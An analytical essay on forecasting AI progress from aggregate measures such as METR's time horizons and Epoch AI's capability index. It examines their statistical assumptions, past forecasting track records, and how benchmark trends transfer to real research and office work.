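Changing a chart's axis doesn't change the forecast. On a chart marked in doublings, the forecast of 64 hours is a straight line and the forecast of 20 hours bends downwards, but converting the chart to hours leaves both forecasts the same. People tend to choose an axis on which the past looks straight, then treat the straightness as a reason to expect the trend to continue. They need some other reason to think that the underlying process adds a fixed amount each year or multiplies by a fixed factor.

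METR's long record rules out linear growth in time horizons measured in minutes. Release dates are not used to calculate the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the exponential growth is a real pattern in the data and not a product of the method. Curves that resemble an exponential are much harder to rule out. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's results. All four fitted equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

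The definition of the quantity can matter as much as the curve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's human data to define the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The difference doesn't show that METR's rate is too slow. Success rates fall for both models and people as tasks get longer, and when the two curves cross at a shallow angle, a small improvement in one can move the crossing point a long way. A claim that AI doubles every so many months is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the quantity that doubles.

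### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They required only that the spline never fall as human time increases. The fuller of their two versions also estimates each task's own difficulty from the AI models' results, so two tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty.

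The resulting curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. A model with a three-minute horizon therefore needs only a modest gain in ability to reach 30 minutes, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger gain. Both are tenfold increases, so they have the same height on METR's chart.

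Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the more flexible curve was just fitting noise by dividing the tasks into five groups, keeping similar tasks together, and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both of their versions were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the advantage came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. The old and new curves almost coincide for the strongest models, so the finding changes how fast AI seems to have improved in those years more than it changes the latest horizons.

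Another of their results partly supports METR's numbers. When Nguyen and Fithian took each model's estimated ability, without converting it into human time, and rescaled it to fit the same chart, it matched the logarithm of METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). Their own improved horizons matched less closely. METR's figures may therefore be a good measure of ability on its tasks, but not always accurate as times in minutes. They are more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how long a task a particular model can handle.

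The reanalysis also found that repeated attempts add less information than one might expect. When one model ran the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. A model usually either can do a task or can't, so METR would gain more precision from new tasks than from further runs of the old ones.

This does not show that human time is the right measure of difficulty for other kinds of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent the work people care about, and they note that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. There is also no reason to expect the nearly straight relation to continue beyond the longest tasks in the set, which take about 30 hours. If the relation flattens again beyond that point, a small gain in ability could raise horizons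 sharply, and if it steepens, horizons would seem to stall. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues have since used need the same check.

### Errors in the human times

METR's method treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few successful attempts or from an estimate. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through to the results, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that people often fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

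Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor multiplies all the horizons by that factor too. With a factor of 2.3, horizons of 4, 8 and 16 hours would become 9.2, 18.4 and 36.8 hours, but each would still be double the last. A factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, the error would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months.

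An error that grows with task length would be worse. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. If the people who did the 16-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the slower group would have needed 32 hours for the longer tasks. METR would then count a rise in the horizon from 1 hour to 16 as four doublings when it was really five, and the true doubling time would be a fifth shorter than the published one.

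### The case for the scales

METR's main defence is that the trend is steep enough to make large errors tolerable. If horizons double every seven months, a tenfold error in all of them is only 3.3 doublings, which moves a forecast by about two years. This argument is convincing for errors that affect every horizon equally, and ErnestScribbler's results support it. It doesn't cover the case where the relation between human time and difficulty changes along the scale. METR agrees that some kind of spline would be better than its simple curve, but explains that it wanted a method people could easily understand and had treated the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought.

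Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150, and a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress. It adds that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, need not be linear in ECI points.

People's impressions are a rough check on whether equal gains on Epoch AI's scale are equally impressive, and in one case they conflict with the scale. When Ho and colleagues included older models, the scale put GPT-4 about 0.6 units above a version of GPT-3 and GPT-5 about 1.0 unit above GPT-4, yet many people found the second jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the second jump felt more gradual because more notable models came out in between, and that the estimates for older models are unreliable because the data are sparse. Lewis thinks the distances are products of the method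 and need no such explanation. People's impressions are a poor standard for judging any scale, but it is hard to say what "impressive" means without them.

A better argument for the ECI is that it shows simple relationships with time and training compute, even though neither is used to calculate it. The leading models' capability rises roughly linearly over time. Among models that share a training recipe, capability also rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. In three generations of Meta's Llama models, ten times as much compute added between 0.28 and 0.46 units. Lewis describes how scientists developed a sound temperature scale in a similar way, by refining thermometers and theories against each other until they agreed, and accepts that AI measurement might develop the same way.

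So far, the ECI's relationships are too loose to do what the laws of heat did for temperature. The effect of compute is more than 50% larger in one Llama generation than in another, and each generation had only four models. Scientists could also test thermometers against fixed points such as the freezing and boiling of water, but AI has few such outside reference points. For now, the ECI's units seem reasonable for comparing gains over a few years, when the models and benchmarks are similar, but much less reasonable for comparing the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the jump from GPT-5 to its successors.

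### Which forecasts need equal units

Many useful forecasts need no units at all. A buyer who wants the better of two models needs only their order, and so does someone who predicts that next year's best model will beat this year's. Other forecasts ask more of the scale:

| Forecast | What the scale has to provide |
|---|---|
| Next year's best model will beat this year's | Order |
| A model will have a 40-hour horizon by a certain date | Order, and a trend that keeps its shape on the chosen axis |
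| Progress next year will be half as fast as this year | Equal units |
| The next model will be twice as capable | Equal units and a true zero |

The 40-hour forecast can succeed even on a scale with unequal units, because METR can check it on its own tasks without deciding how much better a 40-hour model is than a 20-hour one. But ranks alone can't support the forecast, because they depend on how often companies release models. If a company splits one large improvement into ten small releases, its best model climbs ten places instead of one in the same period.

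Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold based on the speed of AI progress, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets it when the rate of overall capabilities progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it might be about to meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

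Whether progress has become twice as fast depends on the scale. Suppose the best horizon is 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours in four successive years. The yearly gains in hours are 1, 2 and 4, so progress becomes twice as fast every year, but its speed is constant when measured in doublings or ECI points. If the doubling time instead fell from eight months to four, progress would become twice as fast in doublings, and also in ECI points as long as the relation between the two measures held. A company that commits to a threshold based on progress becoming twice as fast should name the scale in advance, and a forecaster who reports an acceleration should check that it appears on every scale that seems reasonable.

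## Track record: extrapolated trends and later results

The most direct test of an aggregate is whether forecasts based on it came true, but few of these forecasts are old enough to check. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, and Epoch AI released its index later that year, so forecasts based on either are less than two years old. People have forecast single benchmarks for longer, and the results of those forecasts give a standard for judging the aggregates.

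### Forecasts of single benchmarks

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's machine-learning research group asked professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first predictions with the results. The largest error was on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and a model reached 50.3%. They also underestimated scores on MMLU (57% against a result of 68%) and a video recognition test, but slightly overestimated scores on images altered to fool a network.

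Part of the MATH error was bad luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts closed. But the same forecasters had predicted a score above 50% for June 2025, so progress was about three years ahead of their forecast. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which gave only about a one in four chance that the best score would be above 50.3% in 2026. A commenter pointed out that few models had been tested on MATH by 2021 and nearly all the scores were under 15%. It is hard to predict from such low scores when rapid improvement will start, so the forecasters should have allowed for a much wider range of results.

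Forecasters did much better on 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. They too forecast single benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
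| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |

On the four percentage scales, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. Some of this accuracy came from late information. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about two thirds of respondents answered after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which had already raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-Bench score to 71.7%. Epoch AI gives two likely reasons for the large miss on Cybench: some respondents relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending the past trend, and many thought developers would be reluctant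 to report high scores.

The same people were much less accurate about AI's effects outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one, as the more optimistic respondents expected, would still have produced only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

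Accuracy over one year didn't show whose longer-term forecasts were right either. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and the AI Futures Project suggests that, naively, their good benchmark forecasts would put the world on track for that date. But respondents who expected a later date predicted the benchmarks just as well. The project has since run a survey for 2026, which it can score once the year ends.

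### How fast the time horizon doubles

METR's time horizon has the longest checkable record of the current aggregates. Its published growth rate has changed a great deal:

| Estimate published | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| August 2025 (Greenblatt) | Released in 2025 | 4.4 months |
| January 2026, old tasks | Since 2023 | 5.4 months |
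| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026, harder tasks | Recent public models | 3.6 months |

Much of the fall in doubling time comes from which models the trend line covers. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2019 was still about six and a half months. The choice of tasks matters too. When METR added 73 tasks and removed or changed others, its time horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people matter less, since ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by under 10%.

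The 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is longer than January's figure for models since 2024. The tasks had changed again, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they aren't evidence that horizons grew faster in 2026 than in the previous two years.

Extrapolating from the original seven-month doubling time would have greatly underestimated later progress. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so the trend implied a little over seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours, which the trend would have reached about a year later.

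A more recent growth rate would have given a more accurate forecast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in August 2025 that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically. GPT-5 had just come out with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Extending that horizon for 15 months gives 24 hours at the recent rate and 10 hours at the historical one. Starting from METR's later estimate for GPT-5, 3 hours 34 minutes, gives 37 and 16 hours. The measured 27 hours falls between the two forecasts at the recent rate and is well above both forecasts at the historical rate.

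Predicting a sudden jump would have been less accurate than extrapolating the trend. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that larger training runs might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, about three and a half times what GPT-5 achieved.

In January 2026, Cotra guessed 24 hours by the end of the year, and November's figure was 27 hours. The guess seemed much too low by March, and Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra's review of the forecasts five months before the year's end, still treated it as a miss. The close match is partly luck, because METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but it is a reason not to revise a forecast heavily after one surprising model.

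### A forecast for October 2028

In October 2025, Ho and colleagues made a longer forecast from a much broader aggregate. They estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They projected a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. On the published ECI, where GPT-5 scores 150, the projected score is somewhere between 190 and 200. They also converted the forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

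Their formula relating capability to time horizons allows an indirect check of the forecast after its first year. Adding thirteen months of growth to GPT-5's score gives about 3.25 units, or a horizon of 27 hours. Starting instead from 2.75, the October 2025 value implied by their forecast, gives 39 hours. The measured horizon was 27 hours, at the low end of this range. However, the check tests the index trend and the conversion formula together, so errors in the two may have cancelled out.

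### Whether progress sped up in 2024

A straight line is a good forecast only if the speed of progress stays the same. Epoch AI tested that condition in April 2026 on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code under tight limits.

Epoch AI compared eight curves. Three were made of straight lines, namely a single line, two separate lines for reasoning models and earlier models, and a line that could bend once at any date. The other five curved upwards, and ranged from a line with a slight logarithmic bend, through quadratic, power and exponential curves, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off and measured its errors over the next six months. It then moved the cut-off forward by one model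 and repeated the process.

The two separate lines predicted best on every measure except WeirdML. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't establish a precise growth rate. The finding held up when Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, including one that stops frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

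The winning description benefited from hindsight. The earliest cut-off for the ECI was June 2024, but OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1, until September 2024, so nobody could have drawn the second line at that cut-off. The study therefore supports extending the recent line to later reasoning models, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the break from earlier scores.

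WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained models for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

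### A bend that the tests may have caused

Lewis offers a rival explanation in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. The benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards separate models more sharply and concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. Steady progress could therefore look faster once these benchmarks appear.

METR's trend might have steepened for a similar reason. Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are very short single actions, while most of the rest take many steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its score on single-step tasks rises by five percentage points, but its success rate on 20-step tasks rises from 12% to 36%. A steadily improving model would therefore seem to speed up as it moved from the short tasks to the long ones, which is about where METR's trend steepened.

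Epoch AI argues that the acceleration is real mainly because measures built in different ways agree. The ECI combines whole benchmarks, METR uses human working times, and the mathematics index uses individual questions. Lewis replies that all three moved to tests that separate models more sharply at about the same time, so a shared flaw could explain their agreement. Among the mathematics tests, for example, the only one from before 2024 separates models 30% to 40% less sharply than the later ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such change partway, shows no acceleration.

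WeirdML fits both explanations, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Reanalysis of METR's data helps only a little. Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability without converting it into human time, and their estimates follow METR's published horizons almost exactly. This makes it unlikely that uneven human times produced the bend, but their estimates come from the same mixture of short and long tasks. A better test would run old and new models on one set of tasks that distinguishes between models equally well at every level.

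The dispute hardly matters for forecasting next year's scores on similar tests. If Lewis is right, the recent line is steep because the recent tests are sharp, but it is still the right line to extend as long as the tests stay that way. The dispute matters more to people who want to know whether reasoning models changed the pace of AI progress, or who treat a steeper line as a warning sign.

### An index used as an alarm

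Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI as a warning of this kind, and includes models it hasn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces the speed-up estimates through Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports the company publishes with new models. The estimate was 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a later card for Claude Haiku.

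METR staff spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that scores on the company's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a figure of 1.4. METR thinks either the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

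The comparison period already includes the first reasoning models, so the change in 2024 can't explain this second acceleration, but a single large jump might. Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year and then gains an extra 8 points from one unusually large model. Growth that year is 1.8 times the old rate, but the best forecast for the following year may still be a gain of 10 points. *Over eight months of progress in two* considers this possibility for Claude Mythos Preview. If Anthropic trained Mythos with more computing power than its past trend implied, later models might return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also have optimised its models for the tests in its index.

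Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no other change in speed, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't fully check that argument. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

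METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, based on interviews and internal data, because an index can show that scores rose faster but not why. The index seems useful for detecting large changes in speed, but with estimates as far apart as 1.1 and 2.9, it is too imprecise to show exactly when progress passes twice the earlier rate.

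### When exponentials flatten

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential trend eventually levels off into an S-shaped curve, as the airspeed record did at about 3,500 km/h, but argues that forecasters tend to expect this too soon. UN demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy analysts made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a slowdown, but the next model's result contradicted the prediction. These examples were chosen because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail.

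Past scores can't reveal a distant ceiling. On a standard S-curve, the percentage gap below a pure exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. If the ceiling on time horizons were 1,000 hours, a 27-hour horizon would be 2.7% below the exponential. If it were 100 hours, the gap would be 27%, which is still less than METR's measurement error for the best models. METR says it doesn't fit such a curve because tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the chart, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

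For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, which holds that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. In the essay's version, a trend that has lasted T years has a T / (T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. Counting from 2019, AI scaling has lasted seven years, so the chance of at least two more is 7/9, or 78%. But if the relevant trend is the faster one that began with reasoning models about two years ago, the chance is 50%. The rule has its own reference class problem, because the result depends on which trend the forecaster thinks is continuing.

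Knowing what causes a trend would be a better guide, although it hasn't yet given reliable dates. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that recent gains came from rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts). Developers could raise spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their total budget, but not once it became a large part. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. It estimated the doubling time at about 3.5 months, and November's figure was 3.6, so there is little sign of a slowdown so far. The argument about limits could still be right even if its timing was wrong.

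### How far ahead the aggregates have worked

Small errors in a growth rate compound. The table shows what happens to a forecaster who assumes seven-month doublings when the true doubling time is 3.6 months:

| Months ahead | Forecast growth | Actual growth | Horizon underestimated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 |
| 12 | 3.3 times | 10 times | 3.1 |
| 24 | 11 times | 102 times | 9 |
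| 36 | 35 times | 1,024 times | 29 |

In METR's January data, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from about half to a little over twice its estimated horizon. Even a badly outdated growth rate therefore adds no more error to a six-month forecast than measurement does. It adds considerably more to a twelve-month forecast, so forecasters need to update the rate at least once a year.

Aggregates extrapolated at a recent rate have given useful forecasts about a year ahead. The extensions from GPT-5 and the first year of Ho and colleagues' trend both came within about half a doubling of the measured horizon. Over twenty months, the original METR trend matched the direction of later results but missed the date by about a year. These successes were all checked against the same measurement, so they are closer to one success than to several. They also come from a period without a change as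 large as the arrival of reasoning models.

It isn't clear whether aggregates give better forecasts than single benchmarks, because none of these comparisons used both methods on the same targets. The largest failure was on MATH, a single benchmark where scores were very low at the time, but the 2025 survey shows that people can forecast single benchmarks fairly well once scores have started to rise. The main advantage of an aggregate is that its trend can still be extended after individual tests saturate. This matters most for forecasts several years ahead, and no current aggregate has existed long enough to test those.

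## Observation of real work: how far test trends carry over

A forecaster could predict next year's best time horizon exactly and still be wrong about how much office work the model gets done. The best evidence on how test results carry over to real work comes from autumn 2026, when METR published results on tasks that no program can score, and OpenAI and Google reported how well AI does the work of their own researchers.

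### Tasks that call for judgment

Kinniment and colleagues found in November that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models did worse when success depended on judgment. They produced no useful evaluation designs and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) included a similar test among its five tasks, using a dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

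The designs are improving, though. A year ago METR described the best models' work on this task as "clearly below the bar", and it now describes Opus 5.5's as "borderline above the bar". The number of useful designs stayed at zero while the quality of the designs rose, much as a model's success rate on a ten-step task stays near zero until it gets nearly every step right. But two verbal grades a year apart are too few to extrapolate from, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, adds that METR has only a few judgment tasks and that most of the human times in its new set are estimates.

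METR's reports on single models show the same split. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A benchmark supplies a scoring rule, so the model doesn't have to choose a measure of success, and even a very good score is weak evidence that it can choose one well.

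By September, METR (2026) judged a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which requires little more than timing to score. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

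The result on philosophical arguments is weak evidence that models designed poor evaluations because the task is hard to check, rather than because it is unlike their training data. Philosophical arguments are common in books and on the web, so unfamiliarity is the less likely explanation. But text that grades such arguments is much rarer, so the result doesn't rule it out.

### Why training favours checkable answers

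In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a person or program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind the best attempts more likely. The method therefore needs a huge number of scores.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 programming problems, with 16 attempts at each. A program can run the tests on all 16,000 attempts quickly and cheaply. If the model instead designs AI evaluations, and an expert needs an hour to judge each design, scoring the same number of attempts takes 16,000 hours, about eight years of full-time work for one person. Choosing a research direction is even harder to reward, because a year may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

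Developers can use a second model as the judge, which is fast and cheap but not always accurate. *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026) describes an experiment in which models tended to overrate solutions from systems as strong as themselves or stronger. Training against such a judge could raise a model's scores without improving its work.

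This explains why progress is faster on checkable tasks, but improvement on them may still spread to other work. The better evaluation designs could equally be the result of such spillover or of developers having found ways to reward judgment directly.

### Task lengths inside companies

OpenAI has published two accounts of its own research work. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, a follow-up with the same title, subtitled "The jagged frontier" (2026), examined where coding agents still perform unevenly.

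AI agents' success rates vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a trained model. These are all technical tasks at one company, and many are probably closer to METR's tasks than processing an insurance claim is. If success varies this much within AI research, an index is unlikely to give an accurate success rate for any one type of work outside it.

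Naam's ratios of extrapolated horizons to company ones are a commentator's comparison and not something either company measured, so it matters what went into them. Faisal gives the underlying company figures, from which the extrapolated horizons follow:

| At 80% success | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon on the company's own work | 16 minutes, after an adjustment | About 9 minutes |
| Naam's ratio | 33 | 41 |
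| Horizon that the ratio implies for METR-style tasks | About 9 hours | About 6 hours |

An internal horizon of 16 minutes is compatible with OpenAI's claim that agents can do some tasks that take days, with a person directing them. The horizon is the task length at which agents succeed four times in five, not the longest task they can do.

### How much of the gap is about ability

Naam also gives much higher ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, based on a horizon of 26.7 hours that he reconstructed from ECI scores for the best models on 1 September. METR's results suggest that this horizon is too high, because the 27 hours METR measured in November is a horizon at 50% success. With METR's formula and a β of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or a little under seven hours. About a factor of four in the higher ratios therefore seems to come from converting ECI scores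 into time horizons, not from a difference between tests and work. Without that factor, the gap is roughly 25 to 45 times, which fits Naam's lower ratios fairly well.

The gap also depends on the success rate. If OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours and its 16-minute horizon describe the same agents and similar work, METR's formula gives an internal 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's 27 hours would then be about 12 times as long, rather than 33 times.

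One reason for the difference may be that some of the work people give an agent is impossible, for example because data is missing or the request makes no sense. Naam lists this among the objections to his argument. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon on tasks that somebody could complete, again with a β of 1, has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If 15% of its assignments are impossible at any length, the same model, with no change in ability, has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon then falls to seven and a half minutes, while its 50% horizon falls much less, to 84 minutes.

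Human time may also not be comparable between the two settings. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast on its own codebase as the outsiders it had hired, according to Transformer. If OpenAI and Google count the time their own researchers would need, nine minutes at Google could correspond to between 45 minutes and nearly three hours on METR's scale. That would shrink the gap from 25–45 times to about 1.4–9 times. This correction is very rough, because the comparison of METR's engineers with outsiders covered only a few tasks.

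The company horizons of 9 and 16 minutes fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer METR tasks are barely harder for AI. If the difficulty of company work also barely rises with length in this range, a small loss of ability there would greatly shorten the horizon.

Even so, different units probably don't explain the whole gap, because METR also found a gap within its own tasks. Nathan Witkin's article in Transformer lists five ways METR said its original tasks differed from real ones. A program scores METR's tasks, no other people or AI agents are involved, resources are seldom limited, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment mostly changes only when the model acts on it. METR used 16 such factors to rate how "messy" each task was. No model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Messy tasks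 may also have been longer, which would account for some of the failures.

Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph can't be saved. One of the article's commenters replied that METR had since examined other domains and that the exponential trend probably extends beyond software. If so, the trend can hold across several kinds of task even though their horizons are far apart. The evidence from inside companies fits this reading. Test trends show the direction of progress on real work, but it would be a serious mistake to use the chart to predict how long a task AI can complete in a particular office.

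### When the model succeeds and the work still waits

Results at work can disappoint because a model's capability didn't transfer or because something else limits the output. The invented model Heron did badly at the insurer's claims desk because its capability didn't transfer to claims with missing information. Now suppose that it did transfer, and Heron could settle 90 of the 100 claims that arrive each day, but a manager has to sign every payment and can sign only 40. The insurer would pay 40 claims a day, even with a better model.

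The distinction matters for forecasting because the remedies differ. Fixing Heron's errors requires a better model or better information, and progress on an index may eventually help. Shortening the queue for signatures requires a second manager or a change in the rules, which the insurer could make at any time or not at all.

In software development, AI can raise activity much more than output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

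A bottleneck could produce those figures even if all the additional code were good. If writing code takes a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, then the number of releases grows by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / 2.8).

This equals 1.3 when s is about 36%. The remaining 64% could be deciding what to build, reviewing code, testing it with users and so on. With the same share, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only about 56%. But poor code that people had to rewrite could produce the same totals, and so could a flood of small changes that no release needed. The figures don't show which explanation is right. (They also mix a maximum for coding with a single estimate for releases, so the 36% is only illustrative.)

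Evidence from individual steps is more useful here. OpenAI's agents fail three quarters of complex inference coding tasks. Delays elsewhere in the company can't explain those failures, so they seem to reflect a limit of the agents or of the information they had. In its September post, OpenAI also said that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that it expected overall progress to lag behind those measures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

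METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a more direct method. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment is valuable because stronger engineers might otherwise have chosen the newer model. The method also measures the effect in hours of human work, without converting an index score. But this was a pilot with one task, which a program can score by timing the script, so it is weak evidence about work that needs judgment. It also leaves out delays before and after the task.

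Assessments of whole companies include those delays, but their conclusions differ. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the whole process. METR attributed most of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI and, according to Mowshowitz, saw no bottleneck there that would prevent further acceleration.

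Both findings could be right. The companies may organise their research differently, and "end-to-end acceleration" may be a stricter test than faster growth on an index. Google was assessing itself, and Anthropic's redactions hide much of METR's evidence, so outsiders can't resolve the disagreement. In any case, a similar index score at two companies wouldn't justify expecting the same effect on their research.

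### Mathematics ran ahead of its own record

The gap between tests and work doesn't always make forecasts too optimistic. In December 2026, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than from 1992 through 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

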